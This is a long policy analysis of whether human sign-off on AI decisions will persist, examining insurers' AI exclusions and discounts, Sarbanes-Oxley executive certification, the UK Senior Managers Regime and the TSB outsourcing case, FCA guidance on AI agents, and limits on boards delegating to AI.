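The closest comparison with AI sign-off is the rule in some American states that nurse practitioners can prescribe only under a doctor's supervision. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by between 3% and 16%. They found no effect on infant mortality or on malpractice premiums, which would probably have risen if unsupervised nurses had made serious mistakes much more often. Requiring a doctor's signature on a competent nurse's work thus seems to have raised prices without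 making care much safer.

Whether a given AI system is more like the nurse or the untrained midwife will depend on the task. A system that renews a stable patient's blood-pressure prescription may soon be more like the nurse, if it isn't already. Utah could test this by letting doctors stop approving each renewal and comparing patients' health before and after the change.

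## What insurers exclude and what oversight they require

Licensing rules preserve human sign-off only in licensed professions. Liability insurers, however, insure almost every kind of business, and they want their customers' AI to make fewer mistakes because they pay for the resulting harm. They could therefore make it expensive for a firm to dismiss its human reviewers.

An accounting firm that uses AI to prepare tax returns, for example, might buy professional liability insurance (called errors and omissions cover in the US and professional indemnity in the UK), which pays when a client sues over bad work. The insurer can ask on the application form who checks the returns. It can then exclude AI-related claims, make human review a condition of cover, or charge a lower premium to a firm that reviews carefully. If a client sues, the insurer can investigate what the firm actually did and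 perhaps refuse to pay. So far insurers have relied mostly on questions and exclusions, and have rarely required a human signature.

### What insurers ask about review

In *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to the Lloyd's insurance market in London, Hopkins (2026) suggests that insurers ask who will check an applicant's AI output and what qualifications the reviewer has. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, suggests asking whether there is "always a human reviewer for important decisions or work product", and asking accountants how they verify tax returns that AI has drafted.

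These are lawyers' suggestions, but insurers have begun to act on similar ones. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, summarising a Lloyd's Market Association report, write that underwriters (the people who decide what to insure and at what price) are starting to ask for evidence of staff training and human review. They expect firms with strong controls to get better prices and terms.

A firm can lose its cover if it gives its insurer a false answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack after buying a cyber policy. According to Travelers, the manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but used it only to protect its firewall. They agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. An accounting firm that promised its insurer careful review and then approved returns without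 checking them would be taking a similar risk.

### Exclusions that ignore the reviewer

Most American businesses also carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. Many insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

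The narrowest of the three exclusions, CG 40 48 (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025), removes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. CG 40 47 also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. The Insurance Services Office wrote the third, CG 35 08, for separate policies that cover products and finished work. All three define generative AI broadly, as a learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses.

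None of these exclusions makes an exception for output that a person has reviewed. American courts usually read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal connection, so an employee's approval would probably not restore coverage. A firm with such an exclusion still benefits if its reviewer catches an error, but its insurer won't cover the errors the reviewer misses.

General liability insurance matters little for most office decisions, though, because it seldom covers purely financial losses, such as those from a wrong tax return. Exclusions in professional liability policies would affect the value of a human signature more, and some of them are broader than those in general liability policies.

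W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written an exclusion it calls "absolute" for professional liability policies, policies that protect directors from personal claims, and fiduciary policies, which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. The exclusion removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Hopkins's presentation included a specimen with the same opening words. That specimen also excludes claims over inadequate AI training and procedures, and over promises made by a chatbot, like the one that misled Air Canada's customer. Under such wording, the accounting firm would have no cover if a client sued it for failing to supervise its AI.

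Hamilton, another insurer, excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. Taken literally, this could exclude claims over almost anything that happens in a modern office. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply containing a crucial typo. The employee who failed to proofread the reply is really at fault, but a broad AI exclusion could leave the firm without cover.

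Some insurers have had trouble defining what they want to exclude. The Insurer (2025) found that Cincinnati Financial had started with a definition that covered all AI, then added words that seemed to narrow it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual defined AI circularly, as anything that uses AI. Courts generally resolve ambiguities against the insurer that drafted the policy, so an unclear exclusion may protect the insurer less than it appears to.

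### How common the exclusions are

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain AI exclusions. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). No leading court case had yet tested them.

Filings are better documented, because American insurers generally submit new policy forms to state regulators. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big "I", an agents' association, analyzes filings from January to late April. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions, and two of them, Liberty Mutual and AXA, for almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used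 up the coverage under another policy.

Regulators had approved just over 41% of these filings and refused less than 1%, for reasons such as overly broad language or a missing definition. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives an approval rate above 80% for requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The 41% figure probably includes many filings on which regulators had not yet decided.

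Insurers do not have to use the exclusions they file. Tom's Hardware reported that AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its own immediately. In May, brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had seen sweeping exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, but that most professional policies still did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because a policy that does not exclude AI losses may pay for them.

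Adoption of the standard exclusions appears to have started more slowly than George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, had predicted. He expected 95% of insurers to adopt them immediately. An insurer that excludes AI may lose customers to one that doesn't, and large brokers have objected. In October, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

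### Do policies require human sign-off?

Few policies, if any, appear to make human sign-off a condition of covering AI. The standard exclusions and the absolute exclusion remove cover whether or not anyone reviewed the output.

Some people who advise buyers say insurers give more weight to human review. A press release for design firms, WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, claims that insurers most often settle on a "carve-back", an exception that restores cover for AI used under human supervision, and that firms with sign-off by a licensed professional often get better terms than the standard wording. But it doesn't quote any policy wording. Such terms may well exist in privately negotiated contracts, which outsiders rarely see, though people who sell negotiating advice have a reason to emphasise them.

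The analysts cited by the Big "I" predict that some insurers will introduce exceptions for "disclosed and auditable" AI use. A firm could meet that description by keeping good logs, without having a person review the AI's decisions.

Insurers can require a human check. Some policies against payment fraud pay only if an employee confirmed new bank details by telephone before sending the money. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* advises buyers to ask whether the insurer will make controls such as call-backs and dual approval into warranties, which are promises the customer can lose its cover for breaking. But a telephone call is easy to specify and leaves a record. An insurer would find it harder to write a condition requiring an accountant to read a tax return carefully, and much harder to prove that the accountant hadn't.

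### When the reviewer's mistake is insured

Having a human reviewer can affect cover even if the policy doesn't mention one, because professional policies were developed to cover human error. According to the report that Francis-Pike and colleagues summarise, an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice an AI mistake, but not a fault in the firm's own systems or software. LexisNexis similarly reports that policies typically don't cover cases where an AI system gives wrong information directly to a customer.

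If the accounting firm sends a client a return straight from the AI, its insurer might therefore treat an error as an uninsured software failure, whereas the same error might count as an insured human mistake if an accountant had approved the return first. The accountant's signature is then worth money to the firm even if the accountant catches nothing, which again favours approval without real review.

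Mark Bassingthwaighte is the risk manager at ALPS, which insures lawyers. In *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, he warns that a lawyer who blindly relies on AI may not have provided a "professional service", in which case the policy would not apply. The insurer might also invoke an exclusion for intentional acts, because the lawyer deliberately chose not to check the AI's work.

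An insurer could use either argument to deny coverage for rubber-stamping, but it might struggle to win. Lawyers buy malpractice insurance because they are sometimes careless, and a policy that covered only careful lawyers would be nearly worthless. A court might well decide that a lawyer who filed a bad brief for a client had still provided a professional service, though badly. The intentional-act argument seems stronger when a firm's written procedures allow 20 seconds for each document, because that would be hard to call a momentary lapse.

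### Insurance for the AI itself

As some insurers withdraw from AI, others have started to sell affirmative cover, which names AI risks and insures them. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, developed a liability policy with Chaucer, an underwriter at Lloyd's. Chaucer says it covers failures including hallucinations and model drift, in which a system's performance worsens over time. By 2026 the two companies were offering at least $25 million of AI cover per customer, alongside $10 million of cyber cover, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*.

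Armilla says the cover applies when the AI fails to perform as intended, so the firm does not need to show that a person made a mistake. According to Lloyd's, Armilla decides what to insure partly by evaluating and auditing the model. Munich Re has worked similarly since 2018. It tests a developer's model and insures the developer's promise that the model will keep performing above a certain level.

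The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with certification under AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Developers earn the certificate partly through independent tests for failures such as leaked data and invented answers. The standard also includes flagging high-risk outputs for human review, which is much closer to reviewing exceptions than to signing off on every decision.

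Testudo, which insures companies that use other developers' generative AI, examines its customers less closely. Its policy won't involve "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to the Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

These products make it easier to automate. An insurer can run thousands of test cases through a model before setting a price, and the results will apply to every customer using the same version. It can't easily test the accountants at each firm this way, because they get tired and change jobs. If an accounting firm can insure its AI based on the model's test results, it can dismiss the accountant who signs the returns and still be insured.

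### When a discount pays for the reviewer

Insurance could still give firms a reason to keep human review if review lowered the premium enough. Suppose the accounting firm prepares 4,000 returns a year and its AI makes a serious error in 0.5% of them, or 20 returns. If each error costs the insurer $10,000, it expects to pay $200,000 in claims. It adds 50% for its own costs and profit and charges $300,000.

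An accountant who spends half an hour on each return, at $60 an hour, costs $120,000 a year. If the accountant catches half the errors, expected claims fall to $100,000 and the premium to $150,000. The discount covers the accountant's pay and leaves the firm $30,000 better off.

| Per year | 0.5% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Premium without review | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Premium with careful review | $150,000 | $30,000 |
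| Discount | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of the review | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Firm's gain from review | $30,000 | –$90,000 |

The discount covers the accountant's pay only while the error rate is above 0.4%. At 0.1%, the firm pays $60,000 for insurance, so the discount could not exceed that even if the accountant caught every error. Premiums for separate AI policies range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS, so a firm at the bottom of that range will not hire anybody to get a discount.

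Reviewing only the riskiest returns works better. Suppose the riskiest fifth contains 60% of the errors. Checking only these returns costs $24,000 and catches 30% of all errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, the premium falls by $90,000 and the firm gains $66,000, more than twice what it gains from reviewing everything. At 0.1%, the firm loses only $6,000.

This assumes the insurer can recognise careful review. If it can't, a firm could spend one minute on each return, pay $4,000 for the signatures and claim the same discount as a careful firm. Suppose half the firms that report careful review do this and catch almost nothing. The insurer then expects claims to average $150,000 across all the firms that report careful review, and charges each of them $225,000. The discount shrinks to $75,000, so a careful firm loses $45,000 a year on its reviewer while a rubber-stamping firm gains $71,000. As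 careful firms stop paying for real review, the discount disappears.

The threat of a dispute makes cheating less attractive. Under the United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have charged twice as much had it known the truth can halve each claim payment. If the firm misled it deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium. But insurers normally investigate only after a claim, and they need records of what the reviewer did, which is a good reason for them to ask for logs.

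### Insurers as private regulators

The article *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should require good AI governance as a condition of full cover, instead of excluding AI. It points to cyber insurance, where applicants answer long questionnaires about their security and pay less if their safeguards are good. It also notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed mortgage securities they did not understand, and the guarantees made those securities more attractive. An insurer that gave discounts for human signatures without checking the reviews behind them could repeat that mistake on a smaller scale.

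Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack both the ability and the incentive to make their customers safer. If an insurer spent heavily to learn which kinds of review prevent errors, competitors could copy its requirements for free. Customers who disliked the requirements could also switch to another insurer. Testudo's promise to avoid invasive audits suggests that this kind of competition has already reached AI insurance.

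The lack of data makes the problem worse. The Lloyd's Market Association had to survey underwriters' opinions in 2025 because it had no market data on AI claims. Even with data, insurers would need time to learn whether review works. Suppose careful review cuts a firm's chance of a claim in a given year from 5% to 2.5%. An insurer would need to follow about 900 firms with review and 900 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Clients often sue professionals years after the mistake, and by then most of the firms would be using a different model. Insurers of driverless cars have an easier task because accidents are frequent and usually come to light at once.

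Insurers also worry that AI errors will produce many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods on a production line, leading to thousands of identical claims. If hundreds of accounting firms use the same model, a single misreading of a tax rule could affect all of them in the same tax season. The insurer then can't rely on premiums from firms without claims to pay for the claims of the others.

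Repeated errors also lead to disputes over what counts as one claim. Suppose the misreading costs 20 of the firm's clients $10,000 each, and under its policy the firm must pay the first $10,000 of every claim. The insurer pays nothing if the errors count as 20 claims, but $190,000 if they count as one.

A person can be particularly useful against this kind of error, but does not need to sign every return. An accountant with an even chance of spotting the misreading in any affected return has a 97% chance of finding it after reading five, assuming the error does not fool the same person every time. Reading only one affected return in ten would give the same chance after 50, with a tenth of the work. The accountant could then stop the system before it affected the remaining clients. An insurer worried about correlated losses should therefore care more about whether somebody has the authority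 to halt the system than about signatures on individual returns.

Insurers influence only the firms that buy their policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* notes that few companies have bought affirmative AI cover so far, and that some are considering captives, insurers owned by the business they insure. A large firm without cover may review its AI more carefully, because it pays for every error itself. A firm with few assets has much less reason to, and the compulsory insurance that Shavell considered for such firms works only if some insurer will cover them.

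## Executives who answer personally for what AI does

When a large company has no insurance for its AI's errors, its shareholders bear the losses. The executives who decide whether to keep human review can earn bonuses for saving on reviewers' salaries, and may have left before the claims arrive. Some laws therefore put executives' own money, careers or freedom at risk. The United States does this for company accounts, and the United Kingdom for financial services. Both countries hold executives responsible for how they control a whole system, and seldom require anyone to approve each decision.

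### What American executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told a congressional committee that he was not an accountant. The Act requires chief executives to vouch for their company's accounts even if they are not accountants.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. Each certifies that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have evaluated whether these work, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

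Section 906 requires a shorter certificate and adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing it doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years, though the Act doesn't define the difference between "willfully" and "knowingly".

An officer who honestly overlooks an error commits no crime under section 906. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge in American criminal law, but carelessness does not. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the section. The hospital company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury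 acquitted him on every count. An Alabama judge later ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower.

No chief executive can check a large company's accounts alone, so many companies use sub-certification. The manager of each division signs a statement that its figures are right and its controls work, often after collecting similar statements from the people below. The finance chief relies on the managers' statements when signing the public certificate. The Act doesn't require sub-certification, and a subordinate's signature doesn't relieve the finance chief of responsibility. But the signed statements are useful evidence that the finance chief made inquiries and believed the answers.

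Officers can also lose pay without having done anything wrong. Section 304 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, recover the chief executive's and finance chief's bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct, even by others, leads the company to correct its accounts. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of a car-parts retailer, agreed to return $2.8 million although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. A newer SEC rule requires listed companies to recover any excess bonus from their executives after a correction, whether or not there was misconduct.

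### When AI prepares the accounts

Suppose a company sends two million invoices a year. An AI system reads each contract, decides which quarter the sale belongs to and records the revenue. Checking each invoice for one minute would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 19 people working full time. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require a person to check every invoice, because one wrong invoice is rarely material.

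If a company's accounting AI starts to record many sales a quarter too early, it could inflate revenue by $40 million. A finance chief who certifies the accounts without knowing this has not committed a crime. But her certificate also covers the controls. If the developer has updated the model and nobody has tested it since, she may have certified an evaluation that she knows never took place. She would find it harder to plead ignorance about her own tests than about the AI's mistake.

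The manager who sub-certifies the sales figures has a similar problem. He could once ask a clerk why a sale was in the March accounts. Now he needs a record of the AI's tests, a sample of contracts to compare with its entries, and an alert when revenue changes in a way that can't be traced to orders. Another AI could do these checks, but it could not replace him as a sub-certifier, because the finance chief values his statement partly for what he would lose by lying.

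At larger companies an outside auditor must also test the controls, which makes it harder to pass off a rubber stamp as a review. In 2013 staff at the American audit regulator warned auditors that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review control works. Auditors are supposed to find out what the reviewer looked at and what would have made them object, which the claims handler who approves a draft in twenty seconds would struggle to explain.

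The rules on bonuses give the officers another reason to care about accuracy. Suppose the finance chief received a bonus of $800,000 based on the inflated revenue and would have received $500,000 based on the correct figure. The company must recover the $300,000 difference even if she tested the AI carefully, so, as under strict liability, a signature helps her only if it prevents errors.

### Whether certification made accounts more honest

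In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices did not react significantly when companies certified. Beverly Hirtle (2006) looked only at banks, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to judge, and found that their shares rose. Investors may learn more from an executive's certification when they have few other ways to check the accounts.

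Studies of the years after 2002 suggest that executives did change their behaviour, though not only for the better. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but inflated their profits more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending shortly before the end of the year. An officer can truthfully certify accounts that include such a cut, so executives seem to have moved to a form of manipulation that the certificate doesn't cover.

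It is hard to say how much of this the certificates caused, because the Act also created a new audit regulator and restricted what auditors could sell to their clients, and the trials of executives were in the news throughout. Prosecutors have seldom used section 906, and when they have, they have usually added it to fraud charges they could have brought anyway.

### Britain's senior managers

The United Kingdom introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had struggled to penalise the heads of failed banks, because responsibility was spread over committees and no single person seemed to have made the bad decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, enforce the regime. The FCA supervises how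 firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

A regulator must approve each senior manager, whose statement of responsibilities sets out what they are in charge of. TLT, a British law firm, says firms must give a senior manager overall responsibility for each of their activities and business areas, so any use of AI falls within some senior manager's job. The regulators have declined to create a separate post for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to look first to the head of operations, who usually runs technology, to take responsibility for AI. But it doubts that a senior manager in charge of insurance claims or loan applications could avoid responsibility by blaming the people who run the technology.

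To penalise a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, a regulator has to prove each step of its case. Suppose an insurer's AI wrongly refuses 300 burst-pipe claims.

1. The regulator must show that the insurer broke a rule. FCA rules require insurers to handle claims fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, so this should be fairly easy.
2. It must show that the senior manager was responsible for that activity at the time. The statement of responsibilities will usually settle this.
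3. It must show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. This is the reasonable-steps test, and most of the argument will be about it.

Parliament had intended to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator. The regulator therefore can't win a case against a manager just by showing that the AI failed. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, and to delegate only to an appropriate person whose work they oversee. The delegation rule was written with people in mind, and it isn't obvious how it applies to a manager who hands work to software.

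A senior manager who breaks these rules can face an unlimited fine and a ban from the industry. FCA rules forbid firms to pay such fines for their staff or to insure against them, so the manager has to pay the fine personally, unlike damages.

### Reasonable steps when the AI fails

Addleshaw Goddard describes a senior manager who approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the manager's firm has put imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result sooner, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

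FCA guidance on the conduct rules emphasises "personal culpability", including whether the manager acted deliberately and whether their conduct fell below a reasonable standard. The manager approved the tool deliberately. The lawyers see strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but consider the point arguable under the present rules.

Much would depend on what happened after the launch. If the tool decides 20,000 cases a year, it fails about four customers every working day. If staff notice the pattern and stop the tool after two weeks, about 40 customers will have been treated badly, but if the manager first hears of it at the end of the year, the total will be 1,000. The decision to launch was the same in both cases, but in the second the manager will find it much harder to claim to have been in control.

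Human sign-off on every case might have caught some of these errors, but it would also have brought back much of the month's delay. A regulator could more reasonably ask why the firm did not send the riskiest cases to a person. Addleshaw Goddard interprets earlier enforcement cases to mean that managers should consider carefully what the tool is for, how the firm tests it and how it performs in use, which amounts to supervising a system.

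### The outsourced system at TSB

The closest precedent for relying on AI that somebody else built is the failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved 5.2 million customers from its former owner's computers to a new platform. SABIS, a technology company in the same Spanish banking group, had built the platform and was to run it. The data transferred intact, but the platform failed immediately. Many customers could not use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million.

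In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised SABIS properly. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and the bank had not adequately reassessed whether SABIS could manage them. Abarca had also relied on SABIS's assurances that it was ready without sufficiently investigating the basis for them.

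An insurance executive who buys a claims system from an AI developer is in a similar position. The developer will say the system works, and may supply impressive test results. After the TSB case, it would be risky to launch on that assurance alone. The executive would do better to ask whether the tests used claims like the insurer's own, and who will check the system again when the developer changes the model.

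TSB needed someone with the authority to postpone the launch and enough information to know that it should be postponed. Human approval of individual transactions would not have helped. AI makes the information for such a decision harder to get, because a supplier may be unable to explain its model or unwilling to open it for inspection. Addleshaw Goddard warns that detailed checks on a proprietary tool may not be realistic. If the regulators accept that as an excuse, executives will have a reason to buy systems they can't examine, but if the regulators reject it, some executives will have to do without systems that would have served customers well.

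### What British regulators asked for in 2026

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in financial services, criticising the regulators and the Treasury for what it called a "wait-and-see" approach (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, covering how much assurance senior managers need before relying on AI. It had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability might be holding back adoption. A week later, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts also wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers "on the hook" for AI failures.

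In April the government and the regulators went ahead with reforms of the regime, mainly to reduce its administrative cost, which the government had said in 2025 it wanted to halve. Reducing that cost does not clarify how closely a claims director should watch an AI system.

The FCA had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills to lead a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, which it published in July. The Mills Review placed AI on a scale of autonomy, from tools that assist people to agents that act for them. Freshfields (2026) describe much of it as preparation for a time when customers and firms mostly delegate to AI, which makes accountability and human oversight considerably more complex. Mills still concluded that the existing rules were sound. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers Regime will stay as it is, though the law firm expects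 the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. Slaughter and May asked what happens to that framework when the human in the loop disappears.

The FCA answered the committee on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision of firms. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham's lawyers expect closer supervision and advise firms to have evidence ready. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk that had caused problems at TSB. Other lawyers expect enforcement because the FCA has found AI failings at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

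On 24 November the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent whether they built it or bought it. They must be able to show they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates, and which controls would contain those risks in real time and under stress. A firm that deals with a customer's agent should find out what the customer has allowed that agent to do.

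None of this amounts to a general demand for human sign-off. In its September observations on cybersecurity, the FCA listed human approval as one possible safeguard for higher-risk actions, alongside limits on what a model may do. These observations created no new rules (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The FCA also tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits set in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

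A firm that removes its human reviewers should expect to do more monitoring. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports the FCA's view, in a discussion of market abuse, that automation raises expectations of monitoring. Norton Rose Fulbright advises firms to be able to show that people exercise enough judgement over their AI tools, but does not specify how much is enough.

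One critic, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the October findings barely clarify what the regulator expects. The committee had asked what level of assurance would protect a senior manager, and examples of good practice do not specify one. A manager can learn from them that monitoring is good and over-reliance is bad, but not whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable or how soon to stop a tool that exceeds it.

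The FCA may have good reason to be vague. If it announced that checking one claim in ten was enough, many firms would check exactly one in ten, however risky their systems were. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, told the Mills Review that some of its members wanted worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. Worked examples seem better, because they could show how the reasonable-steps test applies to a case like the 5% failure without setting a quota.

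### What an executive will pay for

A senior manager who takes the regime seriously may still dismiss the claims handlers. Suppose a British insurer has 25,000 disputed claims a year, and careful sign-off costs £60 per claim, or £1.5 million in total. For £100,000 it could instead employ a supervisor who tests the AI, reads samples and can switch it off. The claims director's bonus includes 1% of what the insurer saves compared with careful sign-off. A regulatory penalty would cost the director £1 million, mostly in lost future pay. These figures are invented, including the risk of a penalty.

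| Claims director's position, per year | Sign-off on every claim | Supervisor only | No human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the insurer | £1,500,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| Risk of a penalty | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Bonus from savings | £0 | £14,000 | £15,000 |
| Expected personal loss | £4,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Director's net gain | –£4,000 | £9,000 | –£5,000 |

The director's best option is to keep the supervisor, because requiring human sign-off on every claim would reduce the director's personal risk only slightly further. Personal accountability therefore protects the job of the person who watches the system, but does little to protect the jobs of people who approve its decisions one at a time.

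The result depends on how often regulators act. If every risk in the table were ten times smaller, the director would be only £500 better off with the supervisor than with no oversight. If they were twenty times smaller, the director would do best with no oversight.

A rubber stamp on each claim would cost the insurer only £50,000 a year and raise the director's bonus to £14,500. The director would prefer it to the supervisor if regulators treated the two as equally good evidence of reasonable steps. The TSB case suggests they would not, since the PRA examined what Abarca had done to test a written assurance.

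### How much the British regime has changed

British regulators have penalised very few senior managers under the regime. In the best-known case before Abarca's, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case did not involve supervising a system. Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of what TSB paid, although the damage to an individual's career probably matters more than the fine.

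There may be few cases because the regime deters misconduct. About 95% of the firms surveyed for a 2020 PRA evaluation thought it had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and people who have just spent money on compliance may be inclined to think it worked.

A survey of 196 firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026, gives better evidence of what firms do with AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms answered the survey's detailed questions about agents, and 80% of those had deployed some. Only 2% had deployed agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement, while 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions and 46% had agents that acted by themselves within fixed rules. Firms could report more than one kind. At most 9% used agents,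 or planned to within a year, for tasks such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

This caution fits what the Treasury Committee heard about managers who fear personal liability, but that doesn't prove the regime caused it. Agents were still new, and a bank that lets one move money can lose a great deal even if no regulator penalizes it. Comparing these firms with similar ones in a country without such a regime would be more informative.

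The survey also found that 94% of these firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews of their systems or tests for leaked data. PA Consulting argue that people clearly remain accountable for AI agents, and that the open issue is whether their accountability stays credible. A senior manager with a policy but no monitoring would be formally accountable but have little to show a regulator who asked what the AI had been doing.

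## Whether a board can hand its decisions to AI

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors to run the company or oversee the people who do. At an insurer, a claims director who wants to dismiss the claims handlers may need the board's approval. The board also decides larger matters, such as whether to buy a competitor. AI can already write most of the papers for such a decision, so a board may wonder why it shouldn't let AI make the decision too.

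A board could take advice from an AI system and then decide for itself. It could also delegate a class of decisions to the system, perhaps every investment below $10 million, and review the results afterwards, or give the system a seat on the board and a vote. Company law generally permits advice, permits delegation within limits and rules out the seat. Directors cannot delegate their core duties, just as a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check a brief.

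### Who can be a director

About two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Only directors can sit on the committees that exercise the board's powers, so software can't join those either. In Australia, a director must be an individual aged at least 18.

British law is looser, because one company can be a director of another as long as the board also has at least one human director. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but a decade later the ban had not taken effect. A British firm can't appoint software as a director because software is not a company, but it could appoint a company whose only business is to run an AI model. That company would need a human director of its own.

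Delaware law may also have a gap. Section 141(a) of its corporation law lets a company's charter give the board's powers to another "person or persons", and in Delaware statutes "person" normally includes companies. Shareholders could arguably use such a clause to put an AI firm in charge, though nobody seems to have tried it.

### Delegating without abdicating

Section 141(a) also requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow the board to delegate, which it must do because no board could approve every invoice. But Delaware courts do not let a board abdicate, and they have had to decide when delegation becomes abdication.

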